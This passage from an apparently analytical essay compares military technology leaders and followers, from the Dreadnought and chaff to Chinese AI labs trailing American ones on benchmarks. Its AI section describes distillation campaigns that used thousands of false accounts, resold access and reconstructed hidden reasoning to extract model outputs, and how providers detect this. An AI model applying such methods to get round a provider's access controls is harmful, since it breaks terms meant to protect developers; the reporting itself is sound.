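So whether the Dreadnought was a blunder or a shrewd move depends on how close other countries were to building similar ships, which the Admiralty could only estimate. It also had to estimate how fast German shipyards could build, because plunging works only for a country that can build faster than its rivals. Otherwise the better ship arrives too late. In the winter of 1908–09 the Admiralty came to believe that Germany was speeding up its programme and could now build about as fast as Britain. After a public outcry, the government ordered eight dreadnoughts in the next programme, though it had at first been willing to commit to only four. Germany did not speed up. Historians still disagree about whether the Admiralty made an honest mistake or used the reports to get more money.

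This record is a weak test of the model. Blanken and Lepore knew the history before they wrote the equations, and Fisher's advice, which inspired the model, came from the same navy they used to test it. They also concede that British policy was not consistent. A theory that recommends holding back when the lead is large and fielding everything when it is small can fit almost any decision, unless someone measures the lead independently. Nobody has done that for this period, when ships, guns and engines were all changing at different speeds.

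### A "Dreadnought strategy" for the United States

In 2017 Blanken and Lepore, with Stephen Rodriguez, founder of a firm called One Defense, turned the argument into advice for Washington. In *America Needs a New 'Dreadnought Strategy'* (Blanken 2017), published in *Foreign Policy*, they complained that the United States had no overall plan for deciding when to reveal a new military technology. The title is an odd choice, since their main example is the submarine and Britain did not hold back the battleship Dreadnought.

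Critics of the American stealth fighter programmes argue that the United States should have waited for a serious rival before pushing the technology hard. It began the F-22 programme in 1986 and the F-35 programme in 1994, and spent a fortune on both through a decade when no country dared to challenge it in the air. Russia was in disarray, and China's main battle tank was a design from the 1940s. China then produced its own stealth fighter, the J-31, which the critics thought was probably based on stolen American designs and only marginally inferior. In their view, the United States had paid for both sides' research.

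The dates don't support the part of the argument that comes from the model. China's J-31 first flew in October 2012, nearly three years before the first American F-35 squadron was ready for combat. Reports that hackers had stolen F-35 design data go back to 2009. If the J-31's designers copied the F-35, they copied it from computer files before anyone had fielded it, and keeping finished aircraft out of service would have made no difference. Only better security, or not designing the aircraft at all, could have prevented the theft.

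A rival that steals a design may also gain less than Blanken and Lepore assume. Gilli and Gilli (2018), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that a stealth fighter is much harder to copy than the Dreadnought was. If they are right, the leader has less reason to hold back. In the earlier example, the leader has 10 and the follower has 5. If the follower can reach only 8 after seeing the leader's best, holding back loses the leader 4 points this period and saves it only 2 the next. With g at 0.5, that isn't worthwhile however patient the leader is. It is reasonable to assume perfect copying within one period for a battleship in 1906, but not for a jet engine. The leader has even less reason to hide a new weapon from a rival that lacks the adoption capacity to reorganise around it.

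Farley objected that the comparison was unfair because the Dreadnought mostly combined existing technology in a new way, and was therefore easier to copy than stealth. In *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019), the Gillis answered that much of the Dreadnought's equipment was new too. Fire-control systems for long-range gunnery were only just emerging, and the Royal Navy didn't settle on one until 1913. They added that the F-22 was itself an improvement on earlier aircraft. The F-117 looked as big as a golf ball on radar, and the F-22 as big as a marble. I think the original claim still holds, but with only two cases we can't tell whether the difference comes from the century or the weapon.

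The history of the F-22 suggests that fielding one technology helps a country develop the next. The model leaves this out by assuming that a state's capacity grows at the same rate whether or not it fields anything. Lockheed won the F-22 contract because of its experience with stealth on the F-117, and the F-22's engine developed a technology that the F-15 and F-16 had introduced in the 1970s. A country that designs a weapon without fielding it may find that its next design is worse. The United States partly got around this problem by fielding the F-117 in secret. The aircraft entered service in 1983, but the Air Force did not publicly acknowledge it until 1988, so pilots and engineers learned from using it while rivals had little to copy.

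The 2017 article acknowledges that its advice would be hard to follow in newer fields. The Victorian navy could largely control what came out of the royal shipyards, and today's Pentagon has close relations with the big aircraft makers, but start-ups working on artificial intelligence, biotechnology or 3D printing choose their own customers. If a government declines to use a product that its companies already sell abroad, it denies the technology only to itself. Blanken and colleagues therefore also wanted tighter screening of foreign takeovers, including limits on purchases by state enterprises from countries that have no investment treaty with the United States. Calls to pace AI development rest mainly on the technology's dangers, so they do not depend on the argument about copying.

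They also proposed a new attitude to what the Pentagon calls the "valley of death", the gap between a successful research project and a weapon in service. Officials usually treat the gap as a failure. Blanken and colleagues would fund research more selectively and then choose which results to deploy, and when. This requires an organisation that can deploy quickly once it has chosen. Six months later, in *America's Military Is Choking on Old Technology*, Blanken (2018) complained that Washington was stuck refurbishing obsolete equipment while its rivals invested in new hardware, which would leave it badly placed to deploy new technology quickly.

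Even a country with no plan to copy its rival may have reason to wait if the technology isn't ready. According to *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, American planners tend to overestimate what a new weapon will do in the short term, partly because the armed services compete with one another and programme managers oversell their projects to win money. It recommends independent reviews and investment in stages, and following that advice would sometimes mean letting a rival go first.

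### Chaff, and the rival who already knew

Hiding a technology is pointless if the rival also has it. Germany learned this with chaff, strips of foil that confuse radar. It had tested chaff by 1941 but abandoned it for fear of alerting the British, who had it too. Any radar engineer could work out that strips half as long as the radar's wavelength give the strongest echo.

Britain hesitated for the same reason. Professor Frederick Lindemann, the government's leading scientific adviser, warned that the Luftwaffe would copy the technique and could launch a new Blitz, according to the encyclopedia article *Chaff (countermeasure)*. The commands that defended Britain blocked its use until July 1943. The Science Museum Group's catalogue entry for *Packet containing sheets of uncut radar-jamming foil ("window")* explains that the deadlock arose because neither side was sure that the other knew of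 the technique.

If anyone in Berlin had known the true numbers, the opposite policy would have been better for Germany under the model, because the two countries' capacities were about equal and there was no lead to protect. But a state that sees only what its rival fields cannot tell whether the rival has nothing or is also holding back. The worked example assumes that the leader knows the follower has 5. If the follower were hiding a 10, a leader that fielded 6 would be giving up ground for no benefit.

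With g still at 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.8, the leader should hold back if secrecy is perfect. But if the follower has more than a one-in-six chance of reaching the leader's full level by next period anyway, through spies or its own research, the leader does better to field everything now.

The historian Michael Handel, whom the National Academies quote, called the German decision an "ostrich-like irrational policy." He argued that more than one side will almost certainly develop important weapons at the same time, because the logic of science is universal, and that it is therefore safer to assume the enemy knows as much as you do.

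Handel's rule is too sweeping as a law. The same National Academies study describes the Bombe, the machine that helped Britain read German messages enciphered on the Enigma machine. Britain used the results sparingly so that the Germans would not suspect, and kept the machine's existence secret until the mid-1970s. But the Bombe could be used inside a guarded building. The rule applies much better to chaff, which was simple and had to be dropped over Hamburg.

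Britain's delay in using chaff is easier to defend than Germany's. Its planners worried less about losing a lead than about which side would suffer more if both used it. In 1941 Britain was still recovering from a bombing campaign and depended on radar to stop another. That balance had shifted by 1943, when Britain was sending far more bombers to Germany than Germany was sending to Britain. Smithsonian Magazine's *Fred Whipple Figured Out How to Hide Airplanes From Enemy Radar* (2023) gives the same reason for the wider Allied change of mind, saying the benefits of chaff won out as Allied air superiority grew.

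On the night of 24 July 1943 the RAF dropped chaff over Hamburg and lost only 12 of 791 bombers. The chaff prevented the German air defences from directing their fighters or guns properly, and for a short time British losses fell sharply. The Luftwaffe then reorganised and introduced new methods, some of which tracked the bombers by the signals from their navigation equipment. By early 1944 British losses were higher than they had ever been.

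## Which governments have planned to follow, and in what?

Governments seldom announce that they plan to let a rival develop a technology first. Several have published plans for deciding where to lead and where to rely on others, nearly always companies, allies or another government department. None of the American plans described here proposes letting China pioneer a technology and then catching up. Smaller countries that plan to buy technology they can't invent expect to buy it from friendly countries.

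### The Air Force: lead, follow or watch

The clearest official scheme is in the U.S. Air Force's *Global Horizons* (2013), a study of where the service should put its research money. The world was spending about $1.4 trillion a year on research and development, far more than the Air Force could match, so the study assigned the Air Force one of three roles in each field.

As technology leader, the Air Force would be a main investor and do the inventing itself, in fields such as hypersonic weapons, lasers and cold-atom navigation, which needs no satellite signal. As fast follower, it would quickly adopt and adapt work that others were already funding, such as the Department of Energy's research on energy storage and the computer industry's on high-performance computing. As technology watcher, it would use what others produced in fields outside its main business, such as office computing and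 manufacturing technology. Small groups of experts and stakeholders assigned the roles by consensus and could change them as budgets and priorities changed.

The roles depended on how close a field was to the Air Force's core work and on who else was paying for it. A planner can't use either criterion to judge whether a foreign first mover could keep its lead. Following in high-performance computing made sense in 2013 because American companies were spending heavily on it, but the scheme offers no guidance for a field in which the heavy spenders are Chinese.

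An earlier study, the U.S. Air Force's *Report on Technology Horizons* (2010), gives a reason to lead in at least one field. Werner Dahm, then the service's chief scientist, argued that building a highly autonomous weapon is much easier than proving it will behave, because engineers can test only a tiny fraction of the situations it could meet. A rival that didn't insist on proof could field its weapons sooner, so Dahm wanted the Air Force to lead in methods of certification. A country with strict safety rules can't count on a less careful rival to develop those methods first.

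### Following companies

In 2015 Pearson proposed that in many fields the Pentagon should replace research and development with "replicate and duplicate". The Pentagon would then have to decide which technologies to follow and when to commit money. Pearson wanted forecasting to guide both decisions, and suggested methods such as Delphi surveys, which question a panel of experts in repeated rounds, and growth curves, which project a technology's improvement from its past progress.

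By 2022 Michael Brown, the director of the Defense Innovation Unit, had a more detailed programme. The unit is the Pentagon's office for buying from commercial technology firms. Brown told The Business of Government that 11 of the Pentagon's 14 technology priorities were commercial, including AI, autonomous systems, satellite imagery and rapid launch. The Pentagon had been a first mover since the 1960s, but in these fields it no longer was, and Brown wanted four changes:

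- Each technology would have one owner, who would assess the need and field the product across all the armed services.
- Congress would fund a capability for decades, where it now funds particular programmes, so that the owner could replace products as the market improved.
- The Pentagon would buy through fast commercial-style contracts that avoid the standard federal purchasing rules.
- Officials would stop writing detailed requirements, because a commercial product already exists and the market doesn't need telling what to build.

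Companies that were new to the Pentagon when the unit found them had since won contracts worth as much as $1 billion. Brown still thought this was only a small start, given how much the Pentagon buys.

His count of 11 in 14 is out of date because the Pentagon cut the list to six priorities in November 2025. They include applied AI, but also hypersonic missiles and directed-energy weapons. Those weapons have no civilian customers, so the Pentagon has no company to follow unless it pays for the work.

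The 2016 U.S. Naval Institute article raised a different objection, that a military that trails the market gets the same products as everyone else. It recommended that the Pentagon try to shape the market by sharing development costs, testing and endorsing products, and placing early orders before civilian demand appears. One difficulty is that Washington, which paid for more than half of the world's research and development until the mid-1980s, paid for only about a tenth by 2016. Another is that suppliers can leave. Google bought Schaft, a small Japanese robotics company that came first in a 2013 Pentagon robotics contest, and Schaft's involvement with the Pentagon soon ended.

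### A national strategy with three tiers

In the White House's *National Strategy for Critical and Emerging Technologies* (2020), the first Trump administration accepted that the United States could not lead in every aspect of every technology. The country would lead in the highest-priority fields, work as an equal partner with allies in other high-priority fields, and manage risk in the rest. The risk-management tier was for technologies that had already spread around the world or were too immature to judge. The government would monitor these, then decide whether to avoid, reduce, accept or transfer each risk. This tier is the closest the strategy comes to fast following, but it includes no commitment to catch up.

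The strategy's annex lists 20 fields alphabetically and doesn't assign them to tiers. The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, complained that the strategy gives no criteria for deciding what counts as high priority. The White House may have left out the tiers because publishing the bottom one would have told China where the United States did not plan to compete. But the omission is a serious fault, because an official dividing up a research budget could not tell from the list whether the country meant to lead in AI, semiconductors or agricultural technologies.

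The Biden administration kept the list and revised it in 2022 and 2024. The second Trump administration's main statements of 2025 contain no such tiers. Its AI plan, published that July, is called *Winning the Race*. Its National Security Strategy, published in November, singles out AI, biotechnology and quantum computing as fields in which American technology and standards should lead the world. The Pentagon still plans to follow in one respect, with a 30-day deadline for fielding new AI models, but the leaders it follows are American companies.

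### Countries that cannot lead everywhere

Britain has planned more openly to depend on others. In its Integrated Review of security and foreign policy, published in March 2021, the British government set out three options for any important technology. It could own the technology, leading from discovery to large-scale manufacture. It could collaborate, offering partners something that only Britain could contribute. Or it could get access to the technology from elsewhere through deals and relationships. A companion strategy for the defence industry required nuclear submarines and cryptography to stay in British hands.

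Access is fast following without the building. It saves the most money, but it works only while somebody is willing to sell.

That condition failed briefly in June 2026. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026), by Sam Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington, describes the episode. The American AI developer Anthropic had extended access to Mythos, its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in 15 partner countries. Less than two weeks later, the US government told Anthropic to cut off all foreign users of Mythos and of Fable, a more limited public version. The government later lifted the restriction.

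South Korea grew rich by following, and its presidents have promised for more than a decade to stop. Park Geun-hye's "creative economy" programme of 2013 aimed to turn the country from a fast follower into a first mover, and Moon Jae-in made much the same promise when he launched the Korean New Deal in July 2020. In August 2025 the government chose five company-led teams to build Korean AI models. Its target was at least 95 percent of the performance of the leading foreign models. This is still a follower's target, because it accepts a foreign lead and aims to keep the gap small. That may well be the right goal for a country of 52 million people.

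Winter-Levy and colleagues think the best plan for such countries depends on how fast the most advanced AI improves and on what they call the "frontier premium", meaning how far the top models are ahead of those anyone can get free or cheaply. Combining the two gives four possible worlds.

| | Large gap | Small gap |
|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | Chokepoint World | Transform or Die |
| Slow progress | Tiered Access | Adopt for Advantage |

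Following is easy when the gap between the best models and the rest is small, because a country that loses access to the best model can download one nearly as good. Countries then compete on how well they use the models. When the gap is large, a follower needs the leader's permission. In the Chokepoint World scenario, vast amounts of compute drive rapid gains, and the leading companies have learned to block distillation and guard their methods. The United States can then ration access, and has reason to.

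The four worlds aren't equally likely, because the two variables are linked. Winter-Levy and colleagues point out that progress dependent on huge amounts of compute may produce both fast improvement and a large gap. If so, Chokepoint World, the worst for followers, is also one of the more likely.

They advise controlling something the leader needs, since a foothold in the supply chain is useful in almost every scenario. South Korea already has one, because its companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips require. Such a position takes years to build, so a government that waits for certainty may be too late. Taiwan invested in semiconductors in the early 1980s, long before anyone knew how much they would matter.

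### Who watches, and who responds?

Any plan to follow needs somebody to notice the leader's advance and somebody to act on it.

| Plan | What it follows | Who notices | Who responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Air Force, 2013 | Commercial computing, power storage | Air Force intelligence and research offices | Its research laboratory and purchasing offices |
| Pearson, 2015 | Commercial products, such as new vehicle engines | The Pentagon's own engineers | The Pentagon's purchasing organisations |
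| White House, 2020 | Widespread or immature technologies | National Security Council staff, who coordinate a yearly review of the list | No named agency |
| Michael Brown, 2022 | Eleven commercial technologies | One owner for each technology | The same owner |
| Britain, 2021 | Whatever it chooses to access | An Office for Science and Technology Strategy | The departments that buy |
| South Korea, 2025 | Leading foreign AI models | The science ministry, which evaluates the Korean models | Company-led teams |

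Most of these watchers track companies, which advertise their advances, whereas foreign armed forces hide theirs. The Air Force plan is the only one that assigns this monitoring to intelligence organisations, among them the National Air and Space Intelligence Center, which studies foreign aircraft and missiles. When an enemy changes its electronic warfare equipment, the Air Force has to collect data, develop a counter and reprogram its own systems, a process the study called archaic.

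In 2018, James Kadtke and John Wharton of the National Defense University recommended in *Technology and National Security* that the US government integrate its various technological intelligence functions, so that national leaders would get a full picture of developments abroad. The American share of world spending on science and technology had fallen from about 39 percent in the late 1990s to about 31 percent by 2015, and as that share shrinks, there is more foreign work to watch.

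### An army that only buys

The US Army has moved from developing new technology towards buying it. The National Academies committee that studied its research in 2026 thought this reasonable for many products but dangerous as a general rule. Many important military technologies have only one buyer (a monopsony), and ordinary competition does not produce them. American factories converted quickly to war production in the 1940s. But the committee argued that this worked because the army needed things much like those the factories already made, and there is no guarantee that the same will be true in another war.

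If a rival fields a weapon with no commercial equivalent, a fast follower that no longer knows how to develop weapons can't match it, however much it spends. Even improvised weapons that seem to be bought off the shelf depend on older research. The materials, controls and communications in Ukraine's explosive-carrying drones came from separate lines of work that began long before the war.

The committee went too far in calling industry-led research "empirically" unsustainable. Its evidence is that none of the industrial laboratories that ushered in the digital age survives in its original form. The most famous, Bell Laboratories, depended on a telephone monopoly that no longer exists. But new companies can take over the work of laboratories that close, and private firms now pay for most AI development.

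The committee found that private investment in some of the Army's priority fields was probably orders of magnitude higher than the Army's own, and recommended reviewing the Army's projects in those fields one by one to see whether the money would be better spent on adoption. It also wanted to revise the Army's "lead, follow, adopt" scheme for sorting technologies. The new criteria would include whether a technology has civilian uses, could help the Army respond to surprise or create it, and would preserve freedom of action under attack. These criteria come closer than the Air Force's 2013 scheme to covering what a rival could do with a lead. The committee also judged that missing an innovation is more likely to harm national security than backing one that fails.

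### Jumping to the next generation

Michael Mazarr of RAND thinks that where the United States is already behind, it should often not try to catch up. His *A Networked Leapfrog Strategy to Recapture Technology Leadership* (2026) describes China as the successful fast follower. China makes almost a third of the world's manufactured goods, more than the next nine countries combined, and has state subsidies, complete domestic supply chains and a huge technical workforce. Those strengths matter most in products such as solar cells and batteries, where the basic technology is decades old and competition is over making it better and cheaper.

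Mazarr proposes that the United States and its allies skip the current generation of technology and fund a great many experiments aimed at the next one. His examples are non-silicon chips, mobile networks beyond 5G, new energy sources, medical diagnostics and advanced manufacturing. A new kind of energy technology, for instance, would take away the customers of China's solar factories. He looks for fields where a sharp break with existing technology is possible, different sciences meet, users could adopt the result quickly without rebuilding everything around it, and public money would draw in much more private money.

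The cost is unclear. Mazarr begins by asking where the United States should make investments of between $10 million and $1 billion each, but the programme he proposes would cost tens to hundreds of billions of dollars over several years.

He acknowledges that governments may back the wrong technology, that the money might do more good in education or existing research, and that breakthroughs rarely arrive on schedule. To address the first and last of these risks, he proposes funding many small experiments and letting markets pick the winners. That reduces the risk of backing the wrong technology, but it doesn't make a breakthrough any more likely to come in time.

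Mazarr also recognises the harder problem that the new technology must be easy for customers to adopt but difficult for China to copy, and few technologies are both. He argues that even a lead of a few years would be worth having, because it would wipe out the value of China's investment in the old technology. That is true only if the United States and its allies can turn an invention into mass production before China does. Solar cells are a discouraging precedent, since American engineers built the first practical one in 1954 but China now dominates their manufacture.

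## How have Chinese AI developers followed American ones, and how close are they?

AI is the best-documented case of one country following another, because companies in both countries release models that outsiders can test within hours. In late 2026 the best Chinese models were three to nine months behind the best American ones on most measures. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American.

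### Measuring a lag in months

Testers measure a lag by scoring all the models on the same tasks and counting the days since one of the leader's models first reached the follower's score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) did this for open-weight models with scores from Artificial Analysis, a testing company. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, only because another 29 days had passed.

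Chinese developers' lag behind American ones grows by a day every day until a Chinese developer releases a better model. The lag is therefore shortest on release day, when most of the headlines appear.

Others have measured the lag with different models and tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests Chinese models itself. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) covers hacking skills. Epoch AI combines many test results into one index of general capability and keeps a separate index for hacking, whose results appear in its *Open-weight models*.

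| Source and period | What it compared with the American or closed frontier | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | Best Chinese models, general capability | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, 2026 | DeepSeek V4, nine tests in five fields | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Best open-weight models, general capability | 4 months on average |
| UK AISI, mid-2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.2, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
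| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general capability | 93 days |

### Why the estimates differ

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* drew on 17 benchmarks and put open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, companies across the industry routinely buy training data for tests on which they trail, so American scores benefit too. CAISI included two tests whose questions developers had not seen, which may be one reason its figure is among the highest.

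A small difference in score can change the measured lag by several months, because the frontier advances in jumps. Epoch gave Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, a score of 145.05. The first American model to score higher was OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, so Kimi was nearly seven months behind. If Kimi had scored 2.5 points lower, OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, would have matched it, and the lag would have been almost eleven months.

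Converting points into months is no more reliable. Epoch AI found that the frontier had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. At that rate, the 8-point gap Epoch measured in early 2026 would equal almost seven months. The direct method gave four months, probably because the frontier was rising faster than before.

Percentages are an even worse measure of the gap. *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), in Caixin Global, reports that Stanford's AI Index put the gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 percent in June, down from 9 percent in May. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, put it at around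 3 percent. None of these figures measures how long the gap would take to close. The percentage also depends on the index. In late November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's main index, a shortfall of 28 percent. On the company's Progress Index, the shortfall was 8 percent.

All these measurements leave out models that companies have built but not released. They therefore understate the American lead, because American companies often keep their best models in-house for months while Chinese ones tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to the lead to correct for this, though that figure is a personal estimate.

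### Kimi K3, from third to ninth

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) noted that American officials had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. According to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that China had caught up.

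By mid-September, K3 was ninth. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released better models in the meantime, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

Even in July, the ranking made K3 look closer to the American frontier than it was. K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's measure, which counts from the publication of its weights. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reviewed Moonshot's own results, in which K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 tests but Fable 5 on only 12.

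Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models at hacking. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, in which K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5. In a second test, on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so on an average of 20 flaws.

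User preferences give similar results for general quality. On Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous answers, K3 ranked 22nd in late November, the highest of any Chinese model, according to ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). But Alibaba's Qwen4-Max ranked ninth in front-end development, the building of web pages.

### Published research and hiring

Chinese developers read American research, but sometimes an American product announcement is enough for them to follow, because it proves that something can be done. After OpenAI released o1, several other companies built reasoning models within months. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that DeepSeek's R1, which startled policymakers in January 2025, took about a tenth as much compute to train as o1, though the o1 figure is largely a guess.

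A company that understood a rival's method on the day of release would still need perhaps three months to train a new model with it, and the rival would keep advancing in the meantime. American companies can also read DeepSeek's papers as easily as DeepSeek can read theirs, so published research does little to offset an American advantage in compute.

Waiting makes some training material cheaper. After a model has learned from a vast body of text, developers train it further on specialised data and practice tasks. American companies pay a premium for the newest of this material, but according to ChinaTalk, suppliers often sell it more widely and far more cheaply a few months later.

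Hiring from the United States matters less to Chinese developers than a few well-known cases suggest. Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, and Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, both returned to China from the United States. But of 100 Chinese-born researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025, according to Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. Qian puts pay at Chinese laboratories at about an eighth of the American level. Epoch finds a smaller gap, with junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earning about twice as much as DeepSeek's after adjusting for the cost of living. Either gap makes it hard for Chinese companies to hire people away from the leading American ones.

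### Open weights

Most Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so each can study and build on the others' work. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) describes a cycle in which free models attract users, and their use leads to improvements that attract more users. By March 2026, developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models.

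American companies keep their best models closed, so open weights now carry more Chinese technology to the United States than American technology to China. The best American open-weight model in early December, Amazon's Ergo, trailed Kimi K3.1 Pro by about three months. Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor gave evidence to a congressional investigation into why American firms use Chinese models. The main reasons were that the models are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good.

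Publishing a model's weights makes it hard to charge for the model, because anyone can download it. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Alibaba did not publish the weights of Qwen4-Max.

### Engineering around scarce chips

American export controls officially bar the most powerful chips from China, so Chinese developers have had to get more from less hardware. DeepSeek devised a method, MLA, that reduces the memory a model needs while it runs. It has also been rewriting its software to run on Huawei's Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's. Other companies have rented Nvidia chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia or bought smuggled ones.

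Epoch doubts that a shortage of chips makes a company more inventive. Developers discover efficient methods by running experiments, which need compute, and OpenAI or Google first developed several of the most important ideas of the past decade, including reasoning models. A company with few chips has a stronger motive to use them efficiently, but a company with many can try more ideas and also adopt the efficient methods its rival finds.

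### Distillation

The most disputed channel is distillation. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee in April that Anthropic had linked DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to more than 24,000 accounts and 16 million exchanges with its models. Anthropic judged that the companies' purpose was to train competing models, which its terms of service forbid. ChinaTalk reports that MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of the exchanges, mostly on coding, and that Alibaba was behind a campaign of 151 million exchanges that came to light in September.

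On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, issued a joint notice about distillation. MeriTalk reported that the notice named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies said these companies had taken billions of tokens (the fragments of words that models process) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* describes systems that spread the companies' requests over many accounts and platforms. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about this.

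In a report of 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that "much of the PRC's apparent progress" rested on capabilities taken from American models. They also found that American firms were helping to supply the data that Chinese developers use to train their models.

Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that their progress came from distillation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. When the State Department made similar accusations in the spring, TechRadar quoted an earlier denial by the Chinese Embassy in Washington, which said Beijing "attaches great importance" to protecting intellectual property. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) calls distillation a widely accepted industry technique.

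The Fudan article is right that distillation is a legitimate technique. The American agencies agree, as eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* notes, and CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that OpenAI offers customers tools for it. The American complaint is about false accounts, hidden access routes and broken terms of service, which the Fudan article does not answer.

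The most careful estimate of how much distillation has helped Chinese developers, summarised by ChinaTalk, comes from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. America's top laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as China's. Judging by how capability has risen with compute in the past, that should give them a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that distillation closes about 6.5 months of that gap, which leaves a lag close to the one Epoch measured.

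A sixteenfold difference in compute is four doublings, so each doubling is worth a little over three months. The 6.5 months gained from distillation therefore equal about two doublings, or four times the compute. Epoch, using different evidence, similarly guessed that distillation multiplies a company's effective compute several times, but not enough to close a tenfold gap.

The evidence behind both estimates is thin. Some of it comes from DeepSeek, which distilled R1 into smaller models. These kept most of R1's skill in mathematics but lost more on science questions as they got smaller. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, far more than the roughly 4 billion that are enough to distil R1. But a developer still has to build practice tasks and let its model learn by trial and error, so a rival's answers can't replace all of its own work.

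### The limits of compute

Compute remains the main obstacle for Chinese developers. In 2025 Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on it as MiniMax and Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, combined. In April 2026 Epoch AI thought the gap between the two countries was unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years, because of export controls and because Chinese chip production is hard to expand quickly.

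Chinese chips are not close to making up the difference. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT performs 2 quadrillion low-precision calculations a second, compared with 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin, and moves data to and from memory at about a fifth of Rubin's speed. China can link more of its weaker chips together, and it has more electricity to run them, generating about twice as much as the United States. Qian objects that electricity helps only a country that has the chips, and Huawei cannot yet make enough of them.

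Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu, has said that the gap with American AI may be "actually widening". A company that wants more chips has an interest in saying so, and the figures up to late 2026 show a fairly steady lag rather than a growing one. But American companies are building much larger data centres, and they can use their best models to speed up their own research. If those models become much better at research, the American lead could grow even if the ratio of American to Chinese chips stays the same.

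### How the leaders are closing the channels

Anthropic and OpenAI now look for suspicious patterns of use and hide their models' full reasoning, which is the most useful part for distillers, who train a copy on a model's output. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this has cut the data reaching distillers by 90 to 99 percent. OpenAI says its own testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 percent to under 1 percent. Both figures come from the companies themselves, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the defences.

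ChinaTalk describes two existing ways to get data for distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs. Chinese middlemen resell access to Claude through foreign addresses, and some sell their customers' questions and Claude's answers as training data. Researchers have also trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Coding ability is especially hard to protect from distillation because customers have to see the code and the steps the model took. A distiller can also run the code to check whether it works.

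A company can also keep its best model from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. In September, according to the House report, an American developer found that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete attacks at a comparable level. The committees concluded that the US could no longer assume a safe lead of six months in cybersecurity. But the gap between April and September is five months, and Epoch measured a lag of six to seven months in October. The episode better supports the conclusion that restricting one model gained little time. The restriction was also never complete, because Anthropic had released Fable 5, the public version of Mythos, in June.

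Release delays could work better if all the leading companies joined in. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese developers would then have only older models to learn from, so a six-month delay might set them back about six months. The delay could leave the real gap unchanged while the gap between public models seemed to shrink.

The United States has tightened its rules on Chinese firms renting chips in other Asian countries. Tom's Hardware cites reports that data centres in the region are idle and that Zhipu has postponed releases because it has fewer advanced chips. It expects the Chinese lag to reach as much as nine months. In a post arguing for still tighter controls, Anthropic calls the existing ones "incredibly successful" and attributes the closeness of Chinese models to talent, loopholes and distillation. Anthropic would gain commercially from weaker Chinese competitors, but the institute's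 calculations support the same conclusion.

### By choice or by constraint?

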